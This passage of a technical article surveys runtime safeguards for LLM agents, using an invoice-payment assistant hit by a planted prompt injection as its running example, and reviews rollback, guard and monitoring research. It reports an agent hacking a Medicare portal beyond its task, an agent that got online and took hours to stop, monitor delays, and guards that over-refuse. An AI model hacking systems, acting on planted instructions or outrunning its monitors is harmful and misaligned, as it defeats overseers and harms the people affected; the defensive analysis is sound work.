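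| Final: the exact summary | The wording the employee will receive | Replace the summary or add a warning, ask the bank to recall the money | The same, plus the chance of a revision by the assistant |

Most of the evidence in this case arrives with the invoice text, because a check can then compare the new account number with the one in the supplier notes. The later rows mainly add certainty that the assistant has fallen for the attack. Checking the invoice text is therefore attractive here, since the evidence is already strong and the remedy involves only one line of text. In the payroll case, by contrast, every file is genuine and the danger appears only when the assistant addresses the email.

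#### Moving the deadline

The company can also change *h*. If its payment software holds each transfer for 24 hours and lets staff cancel it, releasing the payment at step 5 no longer completes the theft. The last chance to prevent it moves to the end of the hold, long after a run of a few minutes has finished. Checks on the draft and the final summary can then prevent the loss, because cancelling the transfer becomes one of their remedies. These checks can also use the full record.

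The hold delays payments to genuine suppliers by a day. The company could reduce this by holding only the first payment to a new account, which would still cover the attack. A strict list of payees would block a legitimate first payment that a hold only delays. But a hold helps only if a person or program examines the payment before the hold ends.

The landmarks therefore depend partly on the agent's surroundings. In the same recorded run, *h* comes earlier if the bank sends money immediately than if it waits. A model that labels the run from the text alone may be unable to determine which kind of bank it was.

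### Stopping takes time

A blocking check can stop an action at once, but a parallel check or a monitoring system has to catch up with an agent that is still working. Counting from the moment when the risk becomes visible, it prevents the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harmful action takes effect

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including monitoring and sandboxes. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops research jobs, such as training runs and evaluations. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

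The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains where the 35 seconds come from. A monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The check uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier results, so a stopped job can keep its old permission for a short time. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

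Thirty-five seconds is fast for a large research system, but an agent that takes one second per step could take another 35 steps in that time, and an instant bank transfer in euros arrives within ten seconds. The stop works by refusing the next request to the model, so a tool call that is already running would presumably finish.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to detect a problem and decide to stop the run. Control Room refuses all requests if it fails, which is a safer default than letting the run continue, but other parts of the chain can fail too. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an automatic stop failed in September 2026 and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. For payments and other actions that take effect within seconds, a company needs a blocking check or a hold, because an alarm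 would usually come too late.

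## Repair after an action has taken effect

Once it is too late to prevent harm, the software can still try to repair the damage or warn the people affected. How much a repair can achieve depends on the action. If the invoice assistant overwrites a spreadsheet, the software can restore yesterday's copy. If it pays a genuine supplier twice, the supplier can return the second payment. But if it emails the payroll file to an outside accountant, the disclosure can't be undone once the accountant has read the salaries.

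### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is *reversible* if the software can put everything back as it was. It is *compensable* if a second action can make up for the first, as a refund does for a payment. It is *irreversible* if neither is possible. Many actions fall near the boundary between two of these categories because the repair leaves some effects in place.

| Action | Repair | What remains afterwards |
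|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file that has a backup | Restore the backup | Nothing, unless someone has used the wrong version |
| Deleting a file that has no backup | None | The loss |
| Paying a genuine supplier twice | Ask for a refund | Perhaps a fee, and some days without the money |
| Paying an attacker | Ask the bank to recall the money | The whole loss, if the attacker has already moved it |
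| Emailing a password | Change the password | Anything someone did with it first |
| Emailing a colleague's salary | None | The disclosure |

An email can change class within minutes. The software can delete it while it waits in the outbox, and some mail systems can also pull back a delivered message that the recipient hasn't opened. Once the recipient has read it, a recall removes the message, but the recipient still knows what it said, so the class depends on the content. A correction mostly makes up for a wrong due date, but it can't undo the disclosure of a salary. A log entry that a recall succeeded therefore doesn't show whether the harm is gone.

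*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions before the run into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable ones. An agent may take a non-compensable action only if the company's policy explicitly allows it. This is sensible, but a single label for a whole tool is imprecise, since an email tool could send either a due date or the payroll file. It is safer to label a tool by the worst thing it could plausibly do, then relax the label for narrower uses, such as emails to the employee who made the request.

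### Compensation, from sagas to agents

Databases have long had a way to undo unfinished work. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. To guarantee this, the database often keeps other users away from the data until the transaction ends, which is fine for a fraction of a second but not for several hours. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into short transactions *T₁*, …, *Tₙ*. Each takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction *Cᵢ* that offsets it. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

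*T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C₂*, *C₁*

The order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the assistant creates a supplier record and then books an invoice under it, deleting the record first would leave the invoice without a supplier. A drawback of sagas is that other people can see the result of *T₁* and act on it before *C₁* offsets it.

The developer of an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the compensation plan from a log of tool calls. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. RAC first retries the car booking if the error looks temporary, then has a language model look for another tool that could do the job. If both fail, it uses the log to work out which calls depended on which, then cancels the hotel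 and the flight. If one booking depended on the other, RAC cancels the dependent one first.

To cancel the flight, RAC has to identify `cancelFlight` as the tool that reverses `bookFlight` and find the confirmation number in the earlier result. It takes the pairing from the tool's description or the developer's settings, and uses a language model only if neither contains it. After the rollback, RAC adds a report of it to the agent's prompt so the agent can take it into account in later steps.

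SagaLLM, an earlier system, relies on a language model for much more of the repair than RAC does, including choosing the compensations and finding their inputs. It can also get stuck replanning repeatedly when something unexpected happens. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems, RAC did at least 1.5 to 8 times better on both time and the amount of text the model had to process. A company would care more about how often a rollback left no effects behind, which these figures don't measure.

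RAC has two weaknesses that matter for safety. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is fine for a search tool but wrong for one that sends emails. If a compensation fails, the published procedure stops and reports the error, leaving any remaining actions in effect until someone deals with them. Such a failure is more likely in long runs. If each compensation independently works 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed in a run that needs ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

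A person approving an action would benefit from knowing in advance how to undo it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before the action and shows them to the approver. The paper contrasts this with STRATUS, whose undo agent reverses a recorded stack of actions, so people can examine the rollback only afterwards. For a payment to an unknown account, an empty list of recovery steps would be a useful warning.

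### Snapshots, staged changes and selective undo

A snapshot restores a saved state directly, which suits files and settings. The agent's history must also be restored to the same point. If the software restores a deleted folder but not the history, the agent's prompt will still record the folder as deleted. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together. It also keeps a memory of earlier attempts so the agent can learn from them.

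Another approach is to delay the effects until the end of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts file changes in a shadow copy that only the agent can read, and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is ready, a validator examines all the changes together, and the software then either puts them into effect or discards them.

In one Cordon example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears word for word.

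In a test of 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection completed the harmful action every time. Defences modelled on existing designs stopped 14 of the actions in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows were built around the kinds of risk Cordon is designed to catch, so new kinds of attack would probably succeed more often against it. In five scripted failures, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent passed all 15 checks that it could resume work. This speed applies only to local changes. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only keep a record for an investigation or a compensating action.

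Undoing an old change is harder when newer ones must be kept. *EvoUndo* (2026) tests this on agents that modify their own supporting software. The agent makes a change, then a second, valid one, and the system has to remove only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases because it also wiped out the second change. Recovery programs written by a language model succeeded in 81.0% of cases when the changes affected different parts of the software, and in 43.7% when they affected the same part. A fault is therefore likely to be harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed, because more legitimate work will have built up on top of it.

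Few researchers have measured recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between sessions, found rollback in 27 of 435 works and no measurements of recovery. It recommends deliberately corrupting an agent's state, then measuring how often recovery succeeds, how much work is lost and what it costs.

### AIR

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) adapts the procedure that security teams follow after a break-in. A developer writes rules in three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes a harmful result in plain language, and a remedy. After each step, AIR selects the rules whose trigger names the tool the agent just used. The agent then inspects its surroundings to decide whether the harm has happened.

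In one example, an agent in a simulated home turns on a television and later pours coffee over it. The remedy is to switch off the television to contain the danger, then clean up the spill. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a rule to prevent a repeat. In later runs, AIR checks each plan as soon as the agent produces it and blocks the planned action if the rule applies.

The tests covered agents built on GPT-5 that run code, do simulated household tasks or use a web browser. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the repair had worked. The table adds up the results across all types of risk.

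| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 (of 122 considered repairable) | 535 |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only a small part of its incidents. The researchers marked 18 of the 25 types of risk as impossible to repair, including reading private files, posting them online and deleting them. The agent repaired 22% of all incidents. Some of the 18 labels are debatable because they apply to bugs in code the agent wrote, such as a faulty search pattern, which a programmer could often fix before anyone ran the code.

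Without written remedies, agents had to work out the repair themselves, and their success rate fell from 92% to 81% on household tasks and from 98% to 77% on browser tasks. Repairs also took about 30% longer.

To test whether the new rules prevent repeat incidents, the researchers ran the same tasks three times and kept the rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 on 100 code tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 on 100 household tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 on 50 browser tasks. Each agent needed only 6 to 11 rules, so a single rule often covered several tasks. The later rounds reused the tasks that the rules came from, so the results probably overstate the protection on new tasks.

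AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, but the browser result is weak evidence because the agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. AIR also made safe tasks take 40–44% longer. When an incident occurred, detection took an average of 7 to 12 seconds and repair another 11 to 26, depending on the type of agent. That is fast enough to clean up a spill but often too slow to reverse an instant bank transfer.

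When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection rates were 85% for code, 96% for household tasks and 89% for browser tasks. Some of these rules specified repairs that the agent couldn't carry out, such as "restore deleted file".

### Preparing for a repair before the run

A deleted file can be restored if the software saved a copy before the agent started. The same deletion can be reversed in Cordon's shadow copy but not in the AIR tests. A developer who waits until an incident to plan repairs may therefore find that the best remedy is no longer available.

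Different repairs need different preparation. Restoring a file requires a snapshot from before the change. Compensating for an action requires a log of the original call's details; a bank, for example, needs a payment reference to trace a transfer. Cancelling an action requires a delay between the agent's decision and its effect, such as a 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts.

Planarian, a system summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), takes snapshots of local state and records a compensating action for each remote change, then replays those actions during a rollback. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed.

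Preparation also adds work to every run, including the great majority that go well. Saving an agent's state takes more resources as its context grows, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, which recommends saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint. For the invoice assistant, copying a folder and logging payment references would take almost no resources, while holding payments could annoy suppliers. It makes sense to keep the most burdensome preparation for actions that would otherwise be irreversible.

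### When a repair does damage

A repair is another action, and it can also do harm. Suppose the assistant sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank replies. The bank may already have made the payment, so trying again could pay the supplier twice. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the service discards duplicates. Cordon gives each outgoing action a unique key to help prevent duplicates. Without such a key, the assistant should check with the bank whether the payment went through before trying again.

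Undoing one agent's work can break another's. If one agent makes an accounts entry and a second uses it in a monthly report, reversing the entry makes the report wrong. The repair then has to cover both agents' work, which is difficult if the agents are still running.

*STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for responding to attacks on computer networks, points out that isolating a machine, ending a process or deleting a malicious file can interrupt legitimate services or remove traces that investigators need. One of AIR's example rules has the agent delete a phishing email from the inbox. Moving the email to a quarantine folder would contain the danger just as well and could be undone.

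A service that is running again may still be compromised, because stolen passwords and hidden access can survive a restart. STAIR therefore keeps a map of what the attacker did and which problems remain, and checks the effect of each repair on the live system. It achieved a defence score of 0.95 on test cases held back from development, about 10% above the best alternative.

The invoice attack could leave similar problems behind. Even if the bank recalls the 4,000 euros, the attacker's account is still on the list of payees and the planted line is still in the folder, so next month's run could make the same payment. A full repair would remove both. Software could safely remove the payee, because an employee can add it again if the alarm was false. A person should decide whether to accuse a supplier of fraud.

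### Telling the people affected

When nobody can undo an action, an early warning can still limit its consequences. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent hacked into a portal belonging to another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

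| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. The test file could be deleted, but the reading could not be undone. The weakness that let the agent in was a separate problem, which the agency could fix once it knew. Until then, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

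OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The warning came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of the breach. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Waiting makes a warning more accurate, but leaves the recipient less time to act on it. A short early notice, followed by the details, would have avoided most of this trade-off.

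A warning also has to reach someone who can act. Nobody at the agency saw OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Companies can prepare for this, as for other repairs, by deciding in advance whom to contact and by phoning as well as writing.

The Australian government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Such a duty could shorten the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach but the government didn't. It would do less to shorten the weeks before that, when OpenAI hadn't yet found the breach in its own records.

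## Why a correct detection may not produce a good outcome

Suppose a check correctly flags the planted line in the altered invoice. Depending on what happens next, the company could still lose its money, or it could keep the money but be left with a folder of unpaid invoices.

| After the detection | Theft prevented? | Invoices paid correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| The software adds a warning, but the assistant pays the attacker anyway | No | No |
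| The software ends the run | Yes | No |
| The software removes the line, and the assistant pays the supplier's usual account | Yes | Yes |

Detecting a risk, preventing the harm and completing the task are separate events, and each needs its own measure. The miss rate measures detection, the attack success rate measures prevention, and the safe completion rate measures how often prevention and completion occur together. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), detecting a danger also doesn't by itself prevent harm in robots, and a robot that stops safely may still be unable to finish its task.

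*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that prevention also depends on timing, because the intervention has to succeed while the software is still holding the action.

### Warnings that don't prevent harm

An agent can react to a warning without becoming safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts the consequences of an agent's next action. In one setting, the agent could ask for a prediction and then decide for itself what to do. On a set of digital workflows, agents that asked changed their planned action in 88–95% of cases, depending on the model, but safety improved in only 0–20%. The two ranges have different denominators, so they show a gap but not its exact size.

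In a stricter setting, the software blocked any action with a predicted risk and prompted the agent to revise it. Scores for following the safety rules rose by 3 to 10 points for all four models, but task completion fell for three of them.

Zhao and colleagues then fed the stricter system inverted predictions. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks also breaks few rules, so a useless check can score well when only safety is measured.

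In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with a required protection, such as scanning a file for sensitive data before uploading it. They made the protective service fail and recorded whether the agent carried on without it. In 68 runs, the agent received a genuine report that the protection was missing but still went on with unprotected operations.

### Blocks that leave the task unfinished

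In a separate test, Ma and colleagues compared agents with no guard, agents with a guard that only blocks unprotected actions, and agents with the same guard plus advice on how to meet the missing requirement. The agents had the same tools in all three setups.

When the protective service failed, an agent based on Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks without a guard but only 7 with one. Neither guarded setup, blocking alone or blocking with advice, let an unprotected action through in 576 scheduled runs. A correctly built gate should achieve this, because it enforces the same rule that the test measures. The completion figures are more useful to a company. GPT-4o mini safely finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with advice. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Other models gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro already finished nearly everything with blocking alone.

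In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran AttriGuard, a defence against prompt injection, on 14 tasks with five repeats and tracked what agents did after a block. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals to carry out the attacker's chosen action, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. AttriGuard also blocked nine legitimate actions, and the user's goal failed in all nine runs. This makes sense because a wrong block removes the action the task needs, which is still available after a correct block. The counts are small, but they suggest that false alarms harm task completion more than correct blocks.

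A guard that prevents every attack can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In another test by Ahad and colleagues, on 200 inputs, a monitor called AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16% to 0% and task success from 60% to 28%, so users lost two completed tasks for every attack it prevented. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem with coding agents, which lost some harmless work because of the guard in 55 of 300 runs.

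### The Intervention Paradox

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that accurate detection isn't enough. The paper tests a critic, a small language model trained to read an agent's run so far and predict whether the task will fail. On tasks it hadn't been trained on, the critic had a very good AUROC of 0.94. This means that, given a randomly chosen failing case and a randomly chosen successful one, it gives the failing case a higher risk score 94% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

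When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the software in the rollback setting undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. In the warning setting, it let the action stand and added a message that the task might fail. The researchers tested each response with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted to match real failure rates more closely, for a total of four settings.

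The experiments used 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several documents; 30 general assistant tasks from GAIA; and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The table gives the success rate without the critic and with the best of the four settings.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
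| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Even the best setting cost MiniMax about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The largest gain on ALFWorld was 2.8 points.

#### Why an accurate critic did damage

AUROC measures how well the critic ranks cases, not how often it interrupts a run that is going well. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own. With the critic, the software intervened three or more times on 78 questions, including at least 36 of the 58 that the agent had answered correctly without help.

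The agent's reaction to an intervention can matter more than the critic's accuracy. In one example, the agent had to name the star of the sitcom "Roseanne" who appears in "Scream 2". It had the right answer immediately, but the critic intervened and the agent started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

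Other comparisons support this explanation. Qwen-3-8B scored 57% on HotPotQA alone and 51% with the critic, close to the 49% it scored with random interventions at the same rate. Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that, even with perfect foresight, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would add just 4 to 8 points.

Choosing the better of two finished runs could improve results more, by 7 to 11 points if the choice is always correct. This works for answering questions, but an assistant that pays invoices could pay each one twice if it runs twice.

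#### The condition for a net gain

Suppose an agent fails a share *p* of its tasks without intervention. Intervention rescues a share *r* of those failures, which adds *p·r* to the success rate. It also ruins a share *d* of the tasks that would have succeeded, which subtracts (1 − *p*)·*d*. The net change is

Δ = *p·r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

This is positive when *p·r* + *p·d* > *d*, or

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

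The more an intervention disrupts good runs relative to the bad ones it rescues, the higher the agent's failure rate must be for intervening to be worthwhile.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. The threshold is therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. Since 89% is above this, intervention should help, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points:

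0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

In the HotPotQA pass with 58 correct answers, intervention made 11 of them wrong (19%) and corrected 7 of the 42 wrong answers (17%), a net loss of four correct answers. At these rates, intervention improves the total only when the failure rate is above a threshold of about 53%, and here it was 42%.

The formula is simple accounting, so it must give the right answer when all three rates come from the same runs. It is more useful for forecasting from a small pilot. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on any intervention. Their ALFWorld pilot correctly predicted a gain on the full set, but that is only one forecast. The 56% is a rough estimate, because an agent with an 11% success rate would succeed on only five or six of 50 tasks.

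One table in the paper's appendix is hard to reconcile with the main results. It lists 58 rescued tasks and 13 ruined ones for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a clear gain, but no setting improved GLM-4.7's score on either benchmark. The success rates above are better evidence than these counts.

### From failed tasks to safety

The failures in these tests are wrong answers and unfinished chores, which don't hurt anyone. The formula gives rescuing one task the same weight as ruining another, but when a failure could cause harm, preventing it can be worth losing many tasks.

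If *q* is the share of runs that would cause harm, *a* the share of those harms that intervention prevents, and *b* the share of safe runs it ruins, then intervention is worthwhile when

*q·a* × (cost of the harm) > (1 − *q*)·*b* × (cost of a lost task)

In the earlier invoice example, fraud occurs in one run in 20, each theft costs 4,000 euros and each lost task costs 50 euros. A check with the same rates as the critic in the HotPotQA pass would prevent 17% of thefts and ruin 19% of safe runs. It would save an average of 34 euros per run and cost about 9. The check would be worth having even though only 5% of runs are dangerous, far below the 53% threshold for task failures.

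Prevention also depends less on the agent than correction does. The agent has to find a better approach to correct a wrong answer, but software can block a payment whatever the agent does next. Detection accuracy therefore matters more for a check that can block an action than it did for the critic. If a check can only warn the agent, the agent's reaction matters as much for safety as it does for ordinary tasks.

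Vasudev and colleagues suggest not intervening in an agent's first two steps, because every task that intervention ruined in their analysis was one the agent would otherwise have got right within those steps. But an agent that can make a payment in its first step needs a check at that step, so this advice doesn't generalize well.

### TRIAD

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing guards on Agent Security Bench, which combines ordinary tasks with prompt injections. The guards detected 58.57% of the attacks on average. They blocked fewer than 37.26% of the attacks they detected, and the agent completed the user's task in under 2.31% of those cases. At these rates, the guards detected and blocked at most about 22% of all attacks.

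#### Three decisions

The researchers' own system, TRIAD, checks each action before the agent executes it. Its guard, a model with 9 billion parameters, reads the user's task, the history, the available tools and the proposed action. It writes a short analysis and makes one of three decisions:

- **Proceed:** the software runs the action.
- **Update:** the software returns the analysis to the agent, which proposes a new action for the guard to check.
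- **Refuse:** the agent explains why it can't help, and the run ends without another tool call.

If the assistant proposes adding the attacker's account as a payee, the guard should choose "update" and explain that the instruction came from the invoice, not the employee. The assistant can then propose paying the supplier's usual account. It can revise its proposal up to three times, and the run ends if the guard approves none of the revisions. In the tests, 93.4% of updates led to a "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check, and only 2.5% reached the limit.

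To train the guard, Sun and colleagues had agents carry out 5,288 tasks. They labelled a run "proceed" if it was harmless, "update" if an attacker had hijacked a legitimate task, and "refuse" if the request was harmful. GPT-5.4 wrote the analyses, and the researchers discarded any whose decision differed from the label.

TRIAD cut the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the task success rate from 28.45% to 68.60% across four agents and two kinds of prompt injection. An attack counts as successful as soon as the agent calls the attacker's tool, even if the agent later changes course. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, TRIAD added an average of 5.1 seconds per step.

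#### Where stricter guards do better

TRIAD gives up some protection to complete more tasks. Another experiment used the same loop with the guard model before its special training. The table averages the results over the four agents and both kinds of injection.

| Guard | Attack success | Task success | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Untrained model in the TRIAD loop | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
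| Trained TRIAD guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained guard mostly behaves like a plain block. It lets through about half as many attacks as the trained guard, but with it the agent completes far fewer tasks.

Which guard is better depends on how often attacks occur. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time with the untrained guard and 8.8% with the trained guard, TRIAD. The agent refused 36.9% of harmless AgentHarm tasks with the untrained guard and 17.0% with TRIAD. If each theft cost 4,000 euros and each lost task cost 50, the untrained guard would be cheaper only when more than about 7% of runs were attacks. A company that rarely faces attacks would do better with TRIAD, unless a successful attack could cost much more.

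#### Comparison with ToolSafe

Sun and colleagues compare TRIAD with ToolSafe, an earlier system. The table covers attacks planted in tool results and lists ToolSafe's figure first in each pair.

| Agent | Attack success | Task success | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2% / 6.1% | 16.0% / 61.6% | 51.4% / 13.9% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 2.9% / 7.7% | 10.1% / 75.1% | 40.9% / 7.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4.7% / 6.1% | 10.2% / 81.3% | 91.7% / 39.2% |

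ToolSafe let fewer attacks through with two of the three agents, and with all three when the attacker's text was in the user's own message. A run can count as both a success and a refusal, presumably because the agent refuses the planted instruction and then finishes the user's task.

Sun and colleagues' comparison probably makes ToolSafe look worse than it is. They allowed only five steps and gave no credit for partly finished tasks. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reported task success of 49% and 58% with two other agents under the same kind of attack.

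ToolSafe also gives the agent feedback and lets it continue, instead of only blocking. Mou and colleagues compared this with ending the run, using the same guard model for both. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, ending the run after a detection gave an attack success rate of 0.95% and a task success rate of 20.8%. With feedback, the rates were 1.16% and 42.8%. The setup that ended runs also had an extra input filter, but the results still suggest feedback can double task success with almost no loss of protection.

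The content of the feedback also affects the outcome. In another test by Mou and colleagues, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received only a safety rating and 7% when it also received the guard's analysis. In tests by Vasudev and colleagues, longer warnings about failure raised Qwen-3-8B's HotPotQA score from 49.7% to 54.0% but cut MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The results may differ because ToolSafe's feedback indicates whether the action is linked to an attack, which gives the agent something specific to avoid, while a warning that the answer may be wrong gives little indication of what to change.

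### When revision is the wrong remedy

If the user's whole goal is harmful, there is no legitimate task for the agent to finish. Someone who asks an agent to write and send phishing emails shouldn't get help finding a version that passes the check. TRIAD instructs the guard to refuse such requests, and also to refuse when it can't identify a safe way to finish a legitimate task.

On AgentHarm, TRIAD cut the average harm score from 47.8 to 13.1, compared with 9.9 for the untrained guard. The agents also refused more harmless requests with TRIAD, 12–19% depending on the agent, up from 0–4% without a guard.

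Revision is also the wrong choice when the user no longer has the authority to order an action. If the employee's permission to pay invoices has expired, revising the payment won't restore it. Ma and colleagues treat stopping as the correct result in such cases, so a fair test shouldn't count it as a failure to complete the task.

Revised actions need a limit on attempts, as revised drafts do. *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, gives the agent a fixed number of retries. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that permanently blocks the action once the retries run out and sends a person an alert with the full history and all the feedback. For the invoice assistant, this is better than ending the run, because the employee can phone the supplier about the suspicious account number while the assistant pays the other invoices.

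## How several checks combine: errors, delay and cost

The company could screen the text of each invoice before the assistant reads it, then check each payment before it goes out. How much the second check helps depends on which attacks it misses. Each extra check also adds false alarms and delay.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose either check can stop the theft. The first misses a share *m₁* of attacks, and the second misses a share *m₂|₁* of the attacks that got past the first. The share that gets past both is

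*M* = *m₁* × *m₂|₁*

Errors are independent if a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more and no less likely. In that case *m₂|₁* is simply the second check's ordinary miss rate, and the miss rates of *n* checks multiply:

*M* = *m₁* × *m₂* × … × *mₙ*

If two checks each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, they miss 4% together. But if the second check misses 60% of what the first missed, they miss 12% together. Separate tests can show the same 20% miss rate for the second check in both cases. Out of 100 attacks, for example, it could miss 12 of the 20 that got past the first check and 8 of the 80 that the first caught. At worst, both checks miss the same 20 attacks and the second adds no protection. The company therefore has to run both checks on the same attacks to find out how well they work together.

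A check counts in this product only if it can detect the attack in time. Only trajectory checks can do that in the invoice case, so a system with checks at all four stages may have only one or two that protect the money.

False alarms combine differently, because any one check can stop a safe run. If the checks have false alarm rates *f₁*, …, *fₙ* and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

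*F* = 1 − (1 − *f₁*)(1 − *f₂*)…(1 − *fₙ*)

If each check flags 5% of safe runs, independently of the others, two checks together flag 9.75% and four flag 18.5%. Overlap lowers the combined rate, since two checks that flag exactly the same safe runs together flag only 5%.

The software could instead stop a run only when both checks flag it. In this example, that cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), but an attack gets through if either check misses it. If each check misses 20% of attacks, 36% get through (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The two looks in Claude Code's auto mode work this way, which is why the closer look cut false alarms but raised misses.

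### Long runs and rare attacks

A low false alarm rate per action can be a high rate per run. If a check wrongly flags 0.5% of safe actions, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 actions is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Reducing the share of runs with a false alarm to 5% would require a check that wrongly flags no more than about one action in 2,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an agent often repeats similar actions, so real false alarms probably cluster. Fewer runs would then be affected, but each would have several false alarms.

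Most alarms can also be false when attacks are rare, as with ExpGuard's flags on memories. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack, and a check catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of safe runs. In 100,000 runs, the check catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 999 safe runs, so 11 in 12 alarms are false. The table adds a second check with the same rates and independent errors.

| Rule for stopping a run | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Safe runs flagged | Alarms that are real |
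|---|---|---|---|
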